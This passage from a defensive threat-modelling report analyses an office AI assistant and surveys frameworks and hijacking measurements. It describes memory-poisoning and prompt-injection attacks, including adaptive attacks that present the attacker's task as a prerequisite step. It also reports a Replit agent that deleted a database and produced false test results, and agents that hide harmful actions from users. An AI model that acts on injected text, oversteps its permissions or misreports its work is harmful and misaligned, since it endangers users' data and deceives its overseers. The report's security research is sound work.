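If the team draws the assistant as a single process between the employee and the services it uses, STRIDE gives much the same list of threats as for webmail. The team would probably also notice that the log doesn't show whether the employee or the assistant chose each action. But they could easily miss the threat of a stranger's email containing instructions for the assistant, because the diagram only shows mail arriving in a mailbox.

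The list improves a lot if the team draws the harness, the model, the context and the memory separately. The context is then a data store that strangers can write to, which suggests tampering as a threat. The model acts on what it reads there with the employee's permissions, so a stranger can make use of those permissions, which is elevation of privilege. Outgoing mail, meeting invitations and web searches all come from a process that has read confidential files, so each could disclose information.

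Even with the better diagram, four problems are easy to miss:

- A stranger's false claim can get into memory without anyone breaking into the memory store, because the assistant writes the note itself and has permission to do so.
- The assistant can do harm that nobody asked for, as in a control incident.
- The employee can approve a harmful action because she is tired or the request is misleading. STRIDE prompts the team to ask whether someone could impersonate her, but not whether she is paying attention.
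- The purchasing agent can act on an honest mistake by the assistant. The message is authentic and nobody has altered it, so neither spoofing nor tampering applies.

### OWASP's six questions

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications, starts from what the agent can do. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) contains 17 numbered threats and six questions that lead to them:

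| Question about the agent | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it decide its own steps? | T6 manipulated goals; T7 misaligned or deceptive behaviour; T8 untraceable actions |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucinations |
| Does it act through tools? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected code execution; T16 abuse of agent protocols; T17 supply-chain compromise |
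| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 spoofed or stolen identities |
| Does it need people to take part? | T10 overwhelmed reviewers; T15 manipulated users |
| Does it work with other agents? | T12 poisoned communication; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on groups of agents |

For the office assistant, the answer to all six questions is yes, so the team has to consider all 17 threats. Without memory and the purchasing agent, the list would be five threats shorter. The questions are quick to answer but coarse. For example, the "yes" that adds tool misuse to the list also adds T11, which is mainly about agents that write and run code, and the office assistant doesn't do that.

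The taxonomy covers all four problems that a team using plain STRIDE could easily miss. In one of its T15 scenarios, which would fit the office assistant exactly, hidden instructions lead a business assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with an attacker's, and the user trusts the assistant and sends the money.

The categories overlap, so the number of threats a team finds isn't a good measure of how thorough it was. Agent hijacking comes under both T2 and T6. OWASP's summary of T7 describes harm "without direct malicious input", but its fuller description begins with attackers who use prompt injection. OWASP presents the taxonomy as a reference and deliberately follows no particular method, partly because it thinks methods can put newcomers off.

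In December 2025, OWASP also released a shorter list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, connects it to real events. The list has ten entries, from ASI01 (hijacking of an agent's goals) to ASI10 (rogue agents). All but ASI05 (unexpected code execution) clearly apply to the office assistant. Six entries have a named example, such as EchoLeak for ASI01 and an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini for ASI06. The entries on insecure communication between agents and on cascading failures have none.

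OWASP doesn't always classify an event consistently. In one incident, a Replit coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results to hide the failure. OWASP's taxonomy puts this under supply-chain attacks, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of a rogue agent. A team therefore shouldn't spend long arguing over which numbered category a threat belongs to.

### Memory poisoning

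*Memory poisoning* means putting false or malicious information into an agent's memory so that the agent later acts on it. An attack on the office assistant could go like this:

1. An attacker takes over the packaging supplier's mail account and sends the employee an email about delivery times. It mentions that contracts should now go to a new address.
2. The employee asks for a summary of her mail. The assistant gives her one and saves the new address as a useful note.
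3. Three weeks later, she asks it to send the supplier the renewal contract. The harness adds the note to the context, and the assistant sends the contract to the attacker.

By the third step, a filter on incoming mail has nothing to catch. The attacker also doesn't need to know when the employee will send a contract.

In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until an AI travel agent stores it in memory and treats chartered flights as free. Shared memory makes such attacks worse, because a false refund policy that one customer gets into it could affect every service agent that consults it.

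OWASP recommends checking what goes into memory, keeping sessions separate, and taking snapshots so that the team can restore an earlier version. Checking is difficult because a false note such as "contracts go to this address" is plausible. Recording the source of each note would probably help more. The harness could then refuse to use an address from outside mail as a recipient until the employee had confirmed it. Snapshots help after an attack only if the team can work out when the false note arrived.

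In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) demonstrated a simpler form of the attack on a prototype agent that monitors a computer network. They altered the log file that served as the agent's history and, in a separate attack, flooded the agent with replayed traffic. The attacks delayed the agent's updates and increased its computing load. They consider STRIDE inadequate for agents, but a team using plain STRIDE would look for altered log files, because STRIDE covers tampering with data stores. The case where the agent itself saves the false information is better evidence for their view.

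### Failures that spread between agents

A mistake or an attack can also spread from one agent to another. Suppose the employee asks for 50 sample boxes, but the assistant misreads an old email and tells the purchasing agent to order 500. The message is genuine and comes from an agent whose instructions the purchasing agent is supposed to follow. The purchasing agent can't check the employee's request because the company has denied it access to her email. That restriction would stop a hijacked purchasing agent from reading her messages, but it also makes it harder for an uncompromised one to notice an error.

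OWASP uses the term *cascading hallucination* for false information that grows or spreads as agents reuse it. In OWASP's example, one agent mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one, and later agents confirm the judgement and act on it. Attackers can also exploit agents' trust in each other, for example by passing a request back and forth between two agents until one grants it because it assumes the other has already checked it.

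Signed messages would show that the assistant sent the order and that nobody changed it, but not that the order is correct. OWASP also suggests requiring several agents to agree on critical decisions, which works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three agents wrongly accepts one false claim in ten. All three will accept the same false claim only one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but the rate could stay close to one in ten if they all rely on the same poisoned note. A check against something the agents can't change, such as the payment service's own record of the supplier's account, is more dependable.

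### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. A team divides its system into seven layers, looks for threats in each, and then looks for threats that cross from one layer to another. After that it rates the threats, plans countermeasures, and keeps monitoring the system. The office assistant would divide up roughly as follows:

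| Layer | Part of the office assistant | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The employee, the purchasing agent and outside tools | Someone impersonates the purchasing agent |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and an automatic check on tool calls | Hostile text misleads the automatic check |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and logs | Confidential data leaks through the logs |
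| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers that run the harness | An intruder takes over a server |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness and its software libraries | A library contains malicious code |
| 2. Data operations | Mail search, shared files and memory | False data gets into search results |
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | The model has a hidden backdoor |

The fifth layer reveals a threat that a team could easily miss with the other methods. To investigate an incident, the company needs to save the assistant's full context, which may include contracts, salaries and private messages. Anyone who can read those logs can read the contents of confidential files without permission to open the originals. OWASP's T8 prompts a team to check whether the records are good enough, but not who can see them.

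Tracing a threat across layers also helps the team place its controls. In the memory-poisoning example, the false address starts in an email and moves into memory, both in layer 2. The harness in layer 3 puts it into the context, and the assistant sends the contract through the mail tool in layer 7. The company could stop the attack when the assistant saves the note, when the harness retrieves it, or when the assistant tries to send the contract.

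The drawback is the amount of material. Huang lists 50 threats within individual layers and five that cross layers. Some, such as fake ratings in agent marketplaces, hardly concern the office assistant. A later playbook, MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, takes OWASP's first 15 threats, continues the numbering to T47, and adds 12 "blindspots". OWASP has since added its own T16 and T17, which differ from the playbook's, so a team that cites "T16" has to specify which list.

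*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) applied MAESTRO to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets an agent shop and pay for a user and protects the transaction with signed authorisations, much like the sample-box order. The researchers found 48 threats, rated eight of them high in at least one configuration, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on their own testbed. The signatures protect an order only after it has been signed, so if false product data or a malicious tool misleads the agent earlier, the wrong order can receive a valid signature. In addition to using MAESTRO's seven layers, the researchers divided each transaction into five phases and compared five system designs. STRIDE also needs the system to be drawn this carefully.

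The next table combines the results for the office assistant. The STRIDE column assumes the better diagram.

| Threat | Plain STRIDE | OWASP taxonomy | MAESTRO, as Huang first described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking through hostile text | Yes, if the context is on the diagram | T2, T6 | Layer 7 |
| Memory poisoning | Only if an intruder edits the store | T1 | Partly, as false data in layer 2 |
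| Dishonest or compromised tool | Partly, as spoofing or tampering | T16, T17 | Supply-chain threats across layers |
| Too much authority, or stolen credentials | Yes | T3, T9 | Layer 7 and across layers |
| Failures spreading between agents | Forged messages, but not honest errors | T5, T12, T13, T14 | Partly, across layers |
| Harm that nobody instructed | No | T7 | Partly, as misaligned goals |
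| Tired or misled approver | No | T10, T15 | Barely |
| Missing or leaking records | Yes, if the logs are on the diagram | T8, for missing records | Layers 5 and 7 |

### ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool calls and manipulation of a model's reasoning. For the office assistant, the new category would remind the team to look for hostile text at every element of the diagram. But it would also group hijacking with memory poisoning, and the two need partly different controls.

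ASTRIDE is also a program that reads system diagrams. Several models that can interpret images propose threats, and another model combines their answers. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 automatically generated examples. They report the models' errors over the course of training, which show signs of *overfitting*, meaning that a model does better on its training examples than on new ones. Their sample answers include a case where a model found one threat in a diagram before training and three afterwards.

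These results give little support to the paper's claim that ASTRIDE identifies threats much more accurately. Bandara and colleagues don't report what share of threats the program finds or how many of its warnings are wrong, and they didn't compare it with people using plain STRIDE. Their instructions to the final model also name the four kinds of agent attack it should look for.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps STRIDE's six categories but redefines them. Tampering becomes poisoning data or models, elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to ignore its safety training, and information disclosure becomes recovering training data through repeated questions. These meanings suit a company that trains models better than one that runs an office assistant. For example, if the assistant emails a contract to a stranger, it discloses information that was probably never in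 its training data. A team would need to keep STRIDE's original meanings alongside the new ones.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested STRIDE-AI on one sandboxed chatbot built on the small model Llama 3 8B. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each. After they cleaned the retrieved documents and put labels around the text of emails, the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, fell from 80% to 15%. The figures must be rounded, since 15% of 150 runs is 22.5. More importantly, the result doesn't show that STRIDE-AI helps people find threats, because any method that led a team to adopt the same protections would have produced the same improvement. The researchers acknowledge that a single case is a serious limitation.

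### Catalogues of attacks: ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used against AI systems. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz point out that it doesn't include a procedure for assessing a system. A team that has listed the threat "a stranger's email makes the assistant send out a contract" can use ATLAS to look up how attackers have done similar things and turn those techniques into tests. ATLAS would be a poor starting point for finding harm that involves no attacker, or attacks that nobody has observed yet.

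NIST also has a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies them by the kind of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition, AI 100-2, added an index of attacks and mitigations, with a fixed number for each attack. Indirect prompt injection, for instance, is NISTAML.015. It appears under availability, integrity and privacy because it can disable a system, change its behaviour or leak its data. The index covers predictive AI, such as image classifiers, and generative AI. Agents have only a short section in the main text.

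On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition as SP 2400-102, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and includes a new index of them. Companies could use the index's numbers to show that they mean the same attack, which is hard with the conflicting numbers from OWASP and MAESTRO.

Anthropic complained that AI 100-2 leaves out harm that occurs without an attacker, and the next edition may do the same. The abstract of the new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), still describes a classification based on attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. That classification has no obvious place for an assistant that cancels a colleague's booking on its own initiative, so a company would still need another source for control incidents.

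### Whether agents need new categories

Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point but argues that it needs new or adapted categories for agents. OWASP also wants established methods expanded or mapped to AI threats. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) instead keeps STRIDE's six categories and interprets each for language models. It also shows how much a system's details can affect a threat's rating. The severity score rose when the scenario let an attacker waste a model's tokens without special privileges.

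The best argument for keeping STRIDE's categories is that they describe effects, while many of the new ones describe causes. If a hostile email makes the assistant send out a contract, the effect is information disclosure and the cause is prompt injection. A team that lists these as separate threats may count the same attack twice. The six effects also change less often than lists of techniques such as OWASP's taxonomy, which grew from 15 threats to 17 in its first year.

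But a checklist should help people think of threats they would otherwise miss. Someone who has heard of memory poisoning can easily file it under tampering, but it is much harder to think of it from the word "tampering" alone. The advice to draw the diagram properly has a similar weakness, because a team must already know that the context and the memory need their own places on it, and newcomers may learn this only from the newer lists. Even a perfect diagram wouldn't prompt a STRIDE team to consider a tired approver or an agent that does harm without an attacker.

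Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) have come closest to testing whether the newer methods help in practice. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, they applied three methods designed for generative AI to a small company's system that processes customers' emails and writes market reports. The methods produced different lists of threats and gave limited help with supply chains and human factors.

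The same researchers applied all three methods, though, so the study doesn't show what separate teams would have found. It also didn't include plain STRIDE, MAESTRO or OWASP's agent taxonomy. The researchers judged coverage against an OWASP list of risks for language models, which could favour methods with similar categories. Seven of the company's developers rated the methods after reading a report on the results, but they hadn't applied the methods themselves.

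Aviv and colleagues compared their MAESTRO catalogue with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to write STRIDE analyses. This is a useful check for missing threats, but it doesn't compare teams either. There appears to be no published study in which separate teams applied different methods to the same agent and found different threats. Claims that STRIDE is sufficient or inadequate therefore rest mostly on argument and worked examples, including the office assistant.

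STRIDE can also take a lot of work. The system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues examined had 46 elements on its diagram, so considering all six STRIDE types for each would mean 276 checks. They also cite earlier research that found STRIDE fairly time-consuming and prone to missed threats. A detailed diagram, STRIDE and OWASP's six questions are probably a reasonable combination for a small team. MAESTRO seems more worthwhile when different groups run the model, the servers and the agents, because its layers make it clearer who has to deal with each threat.

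### The office assistant's threat list

A team that combined these methods could identify the following eight threats, which are numbered only for reference. The list leaves out floods of requests because the harness already limits steps, time and money.

1. Agent hijacking: instructions in an email, file or web page make the assistant disclose data or act for a stranger.
2. Memory poisoning: the assistant saves a false or hostile statement and acts on it in a later task.
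3. Tool compromise: a dishonest or hacked tool copies data, changes an action or misleads the model through its description.
4. Excessive or stolen authority: the assistant, the purchasing agent or a thief uses permissions that the task doesn't need.
5. Failures spreading between agents: the purchasing agent trusts a false or hostile message from the assistant and acts on it.
6. Uninstructed harm: the assistant breaches a limit while trying to complete a task, although no attacker is involved.
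7. Failed approval: the employee approves a harmful action because she has too many requests to check or the assistant describes it wrongly.
8. Inadequate or exposed records: the logs don't show who chose an action, or they reveal confidential data to people who shouldn't see it.

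## Measuring hijacking risk: the CAISI tests

Agent hijacking comes first on the office assistant's threat list, but the list doesn't show how often an attack would succeed. Official measurement began at the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI and is now CAISSI. In January 2025 its staff published tests of agents running on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

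### From 11% to 81%

The institute used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank. The agent receives a legitimate user task and a set of simulated tools. While it works, one of the tools returns text with instructions to do something else, called the injection task. If the agent completes the injection task, it counts as hijacked. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* explains that the framework also measures how well agents do the user's tasks, which matters because an agent that refused all work could not be hijacked but would be useless.

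CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff then worked with red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest, so an attack couldn't score well just by exploiting quirks of the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the system around the model.

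Both measurements used the same model. A company that had tested with only the existing attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of about seven.

CAISI also found that an average over different injection tasks can mislead. It looked at five tasks:

- send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient
- download and run a malicious script
- send someone a login code
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day
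- email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand

The average success rate was 57%. The malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer, succeeded often. Large-scale data theft succeeded much less often. It would do far more damage than the harmless email, but both count equally in the average. A company therefore needs a separate success rate for each kind of harm on its threat list.

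Models can respond differently to the same input, so CAISI also tried each of the five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

### Why fixed attacks understate the risk

A fixed set of attacks usually consists of texts that worked on earlier models. Developers can train new models to resist these texts, so a low success rate may show only that a model has learned to handle familiar attacks. A real attacker can study the current defence and look for a way past it.

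In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used *adaptive attacks*, which change in response to the defence. In one version, a program proposes hostile texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and refines the most promising ones. Most of the defences failed against adaptive attacks more than 90% of the time.

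One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. A successful text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the adaptive attack raised the success rate from 2% to 96%.

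These figures don't predict how often real attacks succeed, because the researchers were testing whether each defence could fail at all, not how much effort it would take. They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and when they attacked filters, they let their program see the filter's confidence score. They also point out that testing can never prove a defence robust, and can at best show that determined attempts to break it failed.

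### Public competitions

People can adapt too. In late 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used ordinary tools, as the office assistant does, and 2.5% of the time against coding agents.

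In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid this from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official attack success rate. The higher figure may be more useful for a company's threat model, because an agent that sends a confidential contract to a stranger harms the company whether or not it hides this from the user.

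The rates that Dziemian and colleagues report probably understate how often a skilled attacker would succeed, because they average over every attempt, including beginners' experiments. The researchers call the rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, but this seems too reassuring.

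CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports how well attacks that broke one model worked on others. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much less robust model, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against a well-defended model and expect it to work fairly often on other models.

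CAISI helped design the analysis and planned to use the competition data to improve its own measurements. Gray Swan has repeated the competition with CAISI as a partner, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week bug bounty in which participants attack production agents running in their real harnesses. The bounty should reflect the risk a company faces more closely than the competition does.

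### Rates for 2026 models

By autumn 2026, attacks from earlier rounds of the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind investigated whether this meant developers had solved the problem. They built an attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 texts on the target, for a total of 320 attempts per scenario, and could see the target's responses and share notes with the other agents.

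The attacker's goal in each of the 100 scenarios was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. Harmless goals test whether a model can ignore instructions from the wrong source, since a model might refuse to steal files only because it recognises theft. But the results may overstate how often the same models would do something plainly harmful.

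Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, was hijacked in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within all 320. The Gemini models ran without the additional defences Google can place around them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was hijacked in 99 scenarios.

Anthropic has also published results by number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, released in June, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

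| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Unrelated tool calls | 150 | 66% | Kurakin and colleagues |
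| Gemini 3.8 Flash | The same | 320 | 90% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unrelated tool calls | 150 | 13% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The same | 320 | 34% | Kurakin and colleagues |

The results in the table can't be ranked against each other, because the tests used different tasks and attackers. The task alone can make a large difference. In a restricted coding environment, for example, all 200 attempts to hijack Opus 4.6 failed, even without safeguards.

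An attack success rate can also mean two things. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeed, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, the attacker's chance over all 200 is 0.41%. A company comparing models should find out which one each developer measured.

### From one attempt to many

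The 56% comes from a standard formula. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 2% of attempts succeed, 50 attempts give 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about a 64% chance of at least one success. An attacker who sent the office assistant one hostile email every working day would make 50 attempts in ten weeks.

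The published data don't fit this formula well. If each attempt in CAISI's tests had a 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 attempts would have been almost certain, but the measured rate was 80%. For Opus 4.6 without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% per attempt. The formula gives a near-certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in four scenarios out of ten and never in the other six. The average success rate for a single attempt is 20%, so the formula predicts a success rate of 99.6% after 25 attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly succeed in the four vulnerable scenarios and always fail in the other six, so the actual rate levels off at 40%. CAISI's results look similar. Even a 10% chance per attempt would give a 93%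 chance of success over 25 attempts, so most of the attacks that still failed must have had a much smaller chance each time.

The competition shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts that they would succeed in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. This is only a rough check because they didn't spread their attempts evenly.

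Learning can have the opposite effect and raise the rate. If Gemini 4 Argon's chance of resisting had fallen at a constant rate after the first 150 attempts, attackers would have succeeded in about 26 of the 100 scenarios by attempt 320. They succeeded in 34. Chance could explain part of the gap, but the attacking agents were also building on each other's results. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation gives 90%, which matches the measured rate. This match doesn't show that the attempts were independent, because the effects of learning and differences in difficulty can cancel out.

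A company should therefore use an attack success rate measured over as many attempts as an attacker could realistically make, instead of calculating one from a single-attempt average. It should also check in which scenarios the assistant was hijacked. If the assistant resists 200 attempts to make it send out a contract but soon gives in to attempts to change a calendar entry, an average of the two overstates the first risk and understates the second.

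Limiting the number of attempts helps less than the formula suggests. For example, the company could suspend the assistant's access to outside mail after three suspicious messages. But an attacker who can buy the same assistant can practise on their own account without raising an alarm, then send the company only the text that worked. The company would then see a single attempt with a high chance of success.

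### NIST's proof

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, and cited it as support for moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of consistent mathematical rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs.

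Vassilev's 2025 preprint sets out the argument, which begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length:

1. An organisation has a policy that forbids some prompts. Anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless padding, so there are infinitely many of them.
2. The organisation's guardrails act as a *checker*, which accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.
3. Take the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
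4. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, and output that prompt. The program needs only about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to store the number *n*, plus a fixed amount for its other instructions. If *n* is a million, storing it takes about 20 bits.
5. For a large enough *n*, the search program is much shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

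Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will get past any policy, but the proof alone doesn't establish this. The statement that the checker can't verify is about how long a program must be to output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, though it would make the system unusable. Vassilev's conclusion also requires the assumption that guardrails must let useful prompts through and can't always distinguish them from harmful ones. Vassilev supports this with examples of ambiguous language, which are persuasive but aren't part of the proof.

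A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. In principle, a finite list could then contain every forbidden prompt, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>4,699</sup> possible texts of 1,000 tokens, far too many for anyone to check.

The proof doesn't include a method for finding a prompt that works, or an estimate of how common such prompts are or how hard they are to find. It covers attacks through the main prompt, although retrieved documents can also confuse guardrails, according to the preprint. It also doesn't show that an attacker can get around a missing permission. For example, an email can't make the office assistant call a payment tool it doesn't have.

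NIST's practical advice has three parts: have red teams keep looking for new attacks, update the guardrails regularly, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly from successful attacks. Vassilev's aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The advice is sensible even without the proof, and the test results support it more directly. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker Gemini attackers in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. When Argon itself was the attacker, attacks succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. A company's test results can therefore become outdated when a stronger attacking model appears, even if the company's agent hasn't changed.

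## One agent taken through the NIST AI RMF

The AI RMF covers whether a company should use the office assistant, who may switch it off, and who is responsible for a loss. A measured attack success rate doesn't settle those decisions. A company with a threat list for the assistant can go through the framework's subcategories and give each threat a test, a response and an owner.

Taking an agent through the framework would draw on three NIST texts. *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the framework document AI 100-1, states the outcomes. The Playbook suggests actions for each outcome. The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), adds actions for generative models to many of the framework's subcategories.

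All three predate most agents of this kind. The latest changes to the Playbook's suggestions recorded in NIST's *Playbook Audit Log* are from March 2023, 20 months before Anthropic introduced MCP. In the profile, NIST mentions autonomous agents only once, in a list of security threats. The profile describes indirect prompt injection clearly, but its advice that organisations use threat modelling is a single line that names no method.

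The table below matches the assistant's threats to 13 subcategories. The threats keep their earlier numbers: (1) hijacking, (2) memory poisoning, (3) tool compromise, (4) excessive or stolen authority, (5) failures spreading between agents, (6) uninstructed harm, (7) failed approval, and (8) inadequate or exposed records. NIST doesn't link its subcategories to threats like these, so the last column is a matter of judgement.

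| Subcategory | Outcome, in short | What the company records for the assistant | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.6 | Inventory of AI systems | The assistant and the purchasing agent, with their tools and permissions | 3, 4 |
| GOVERN 2.1 | Clear roles and lines of communication | Who owns the risk, who tests, who can switch it off | All |
| GOVERN 6.1 | Policies on third-party risks | Terms for the room-booking firm and the model's developer | 3 |
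| MAP 1.1 | Purpose, users, setting and assumptions | Permitted tasks, excluded tasks, and the reason for each limit | 4, 6 |
| MAP 3.5 | Processes for human oversight | Which actions need approval, and how well approval works | 7 |
| MAP 4.1 | Ways of mapping the risks of components | Every outside part, and who can change it | 3, 5 |
| MAP 5.1 | Likelihood and magnitude of each impact | An estimate for each threat, with its evidence | All |
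| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitoring in production | Logs of tool calls, with alerts for unusual combinations | 2, 5, 6, 8 |
| MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluation of security and resilience | Attack tests, with separate results for each kind of harm | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| MANAGE 1.3 | Responses to high-priority risks | What the company does about each threat | All |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Ways to override or deactivate a system | Shutdown thresholds, and how to cancel access tokens | 1, 4, 5, 6 |
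| MANAGE 4.1 | Plans for monitoring, incidents and changes | Who reads the alerts and what they do next | 3, 6, 8 |
| MANAGE 4.3 | Communication and tracking of incidents and errors | A log of incidents and near-misses, with contacts outside the company | 5, 6, 8 |

### Govern: inventory, roles and suppliers

NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern and then move on to Map. The Playbook suggests that each entry in the GOVERN 1.6 inventory include system documentation, incident response plans and the names of the people responsible. The profile adds known problems, oversight roles and the version of the underlying model. Neither list includes the tools an agent can call or the permissions it holds. The company should add both, because if a booking tool is hacked, the security team has to find every agent that uses it.

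In the profile, NIST also suggests that organisations define any exemptions for generative AI embedded in other software. An office assistant may well be added to the mail program as a new button, so a company that exempted all embedded AI could leave out the one system able to send its contracts to strangers.

To meet GOVERN 2.1, the company has to name the people responsible for managing the assistant's risks. NIST recommends managing development and testing separately so that testers can object freely. A small company may not have two teams, but whoever set up the assistant shouldn't be the only person to test it.

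GOVERN 6.1 covers suppliers. The profile's suggestions include a list of approved providers, an inventory of outside firms with access to the organisation's content, and contracts that let the organisation evaluate a supplier's processes. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, government guidance published in April 2024, goes further and tells organisations to require a threat model from the AI system's primary developer. The company could ask the room-booking firm for one too, along with notice before the firm changes the tool's description or address.

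### Map: purpose, oversight, components and impact

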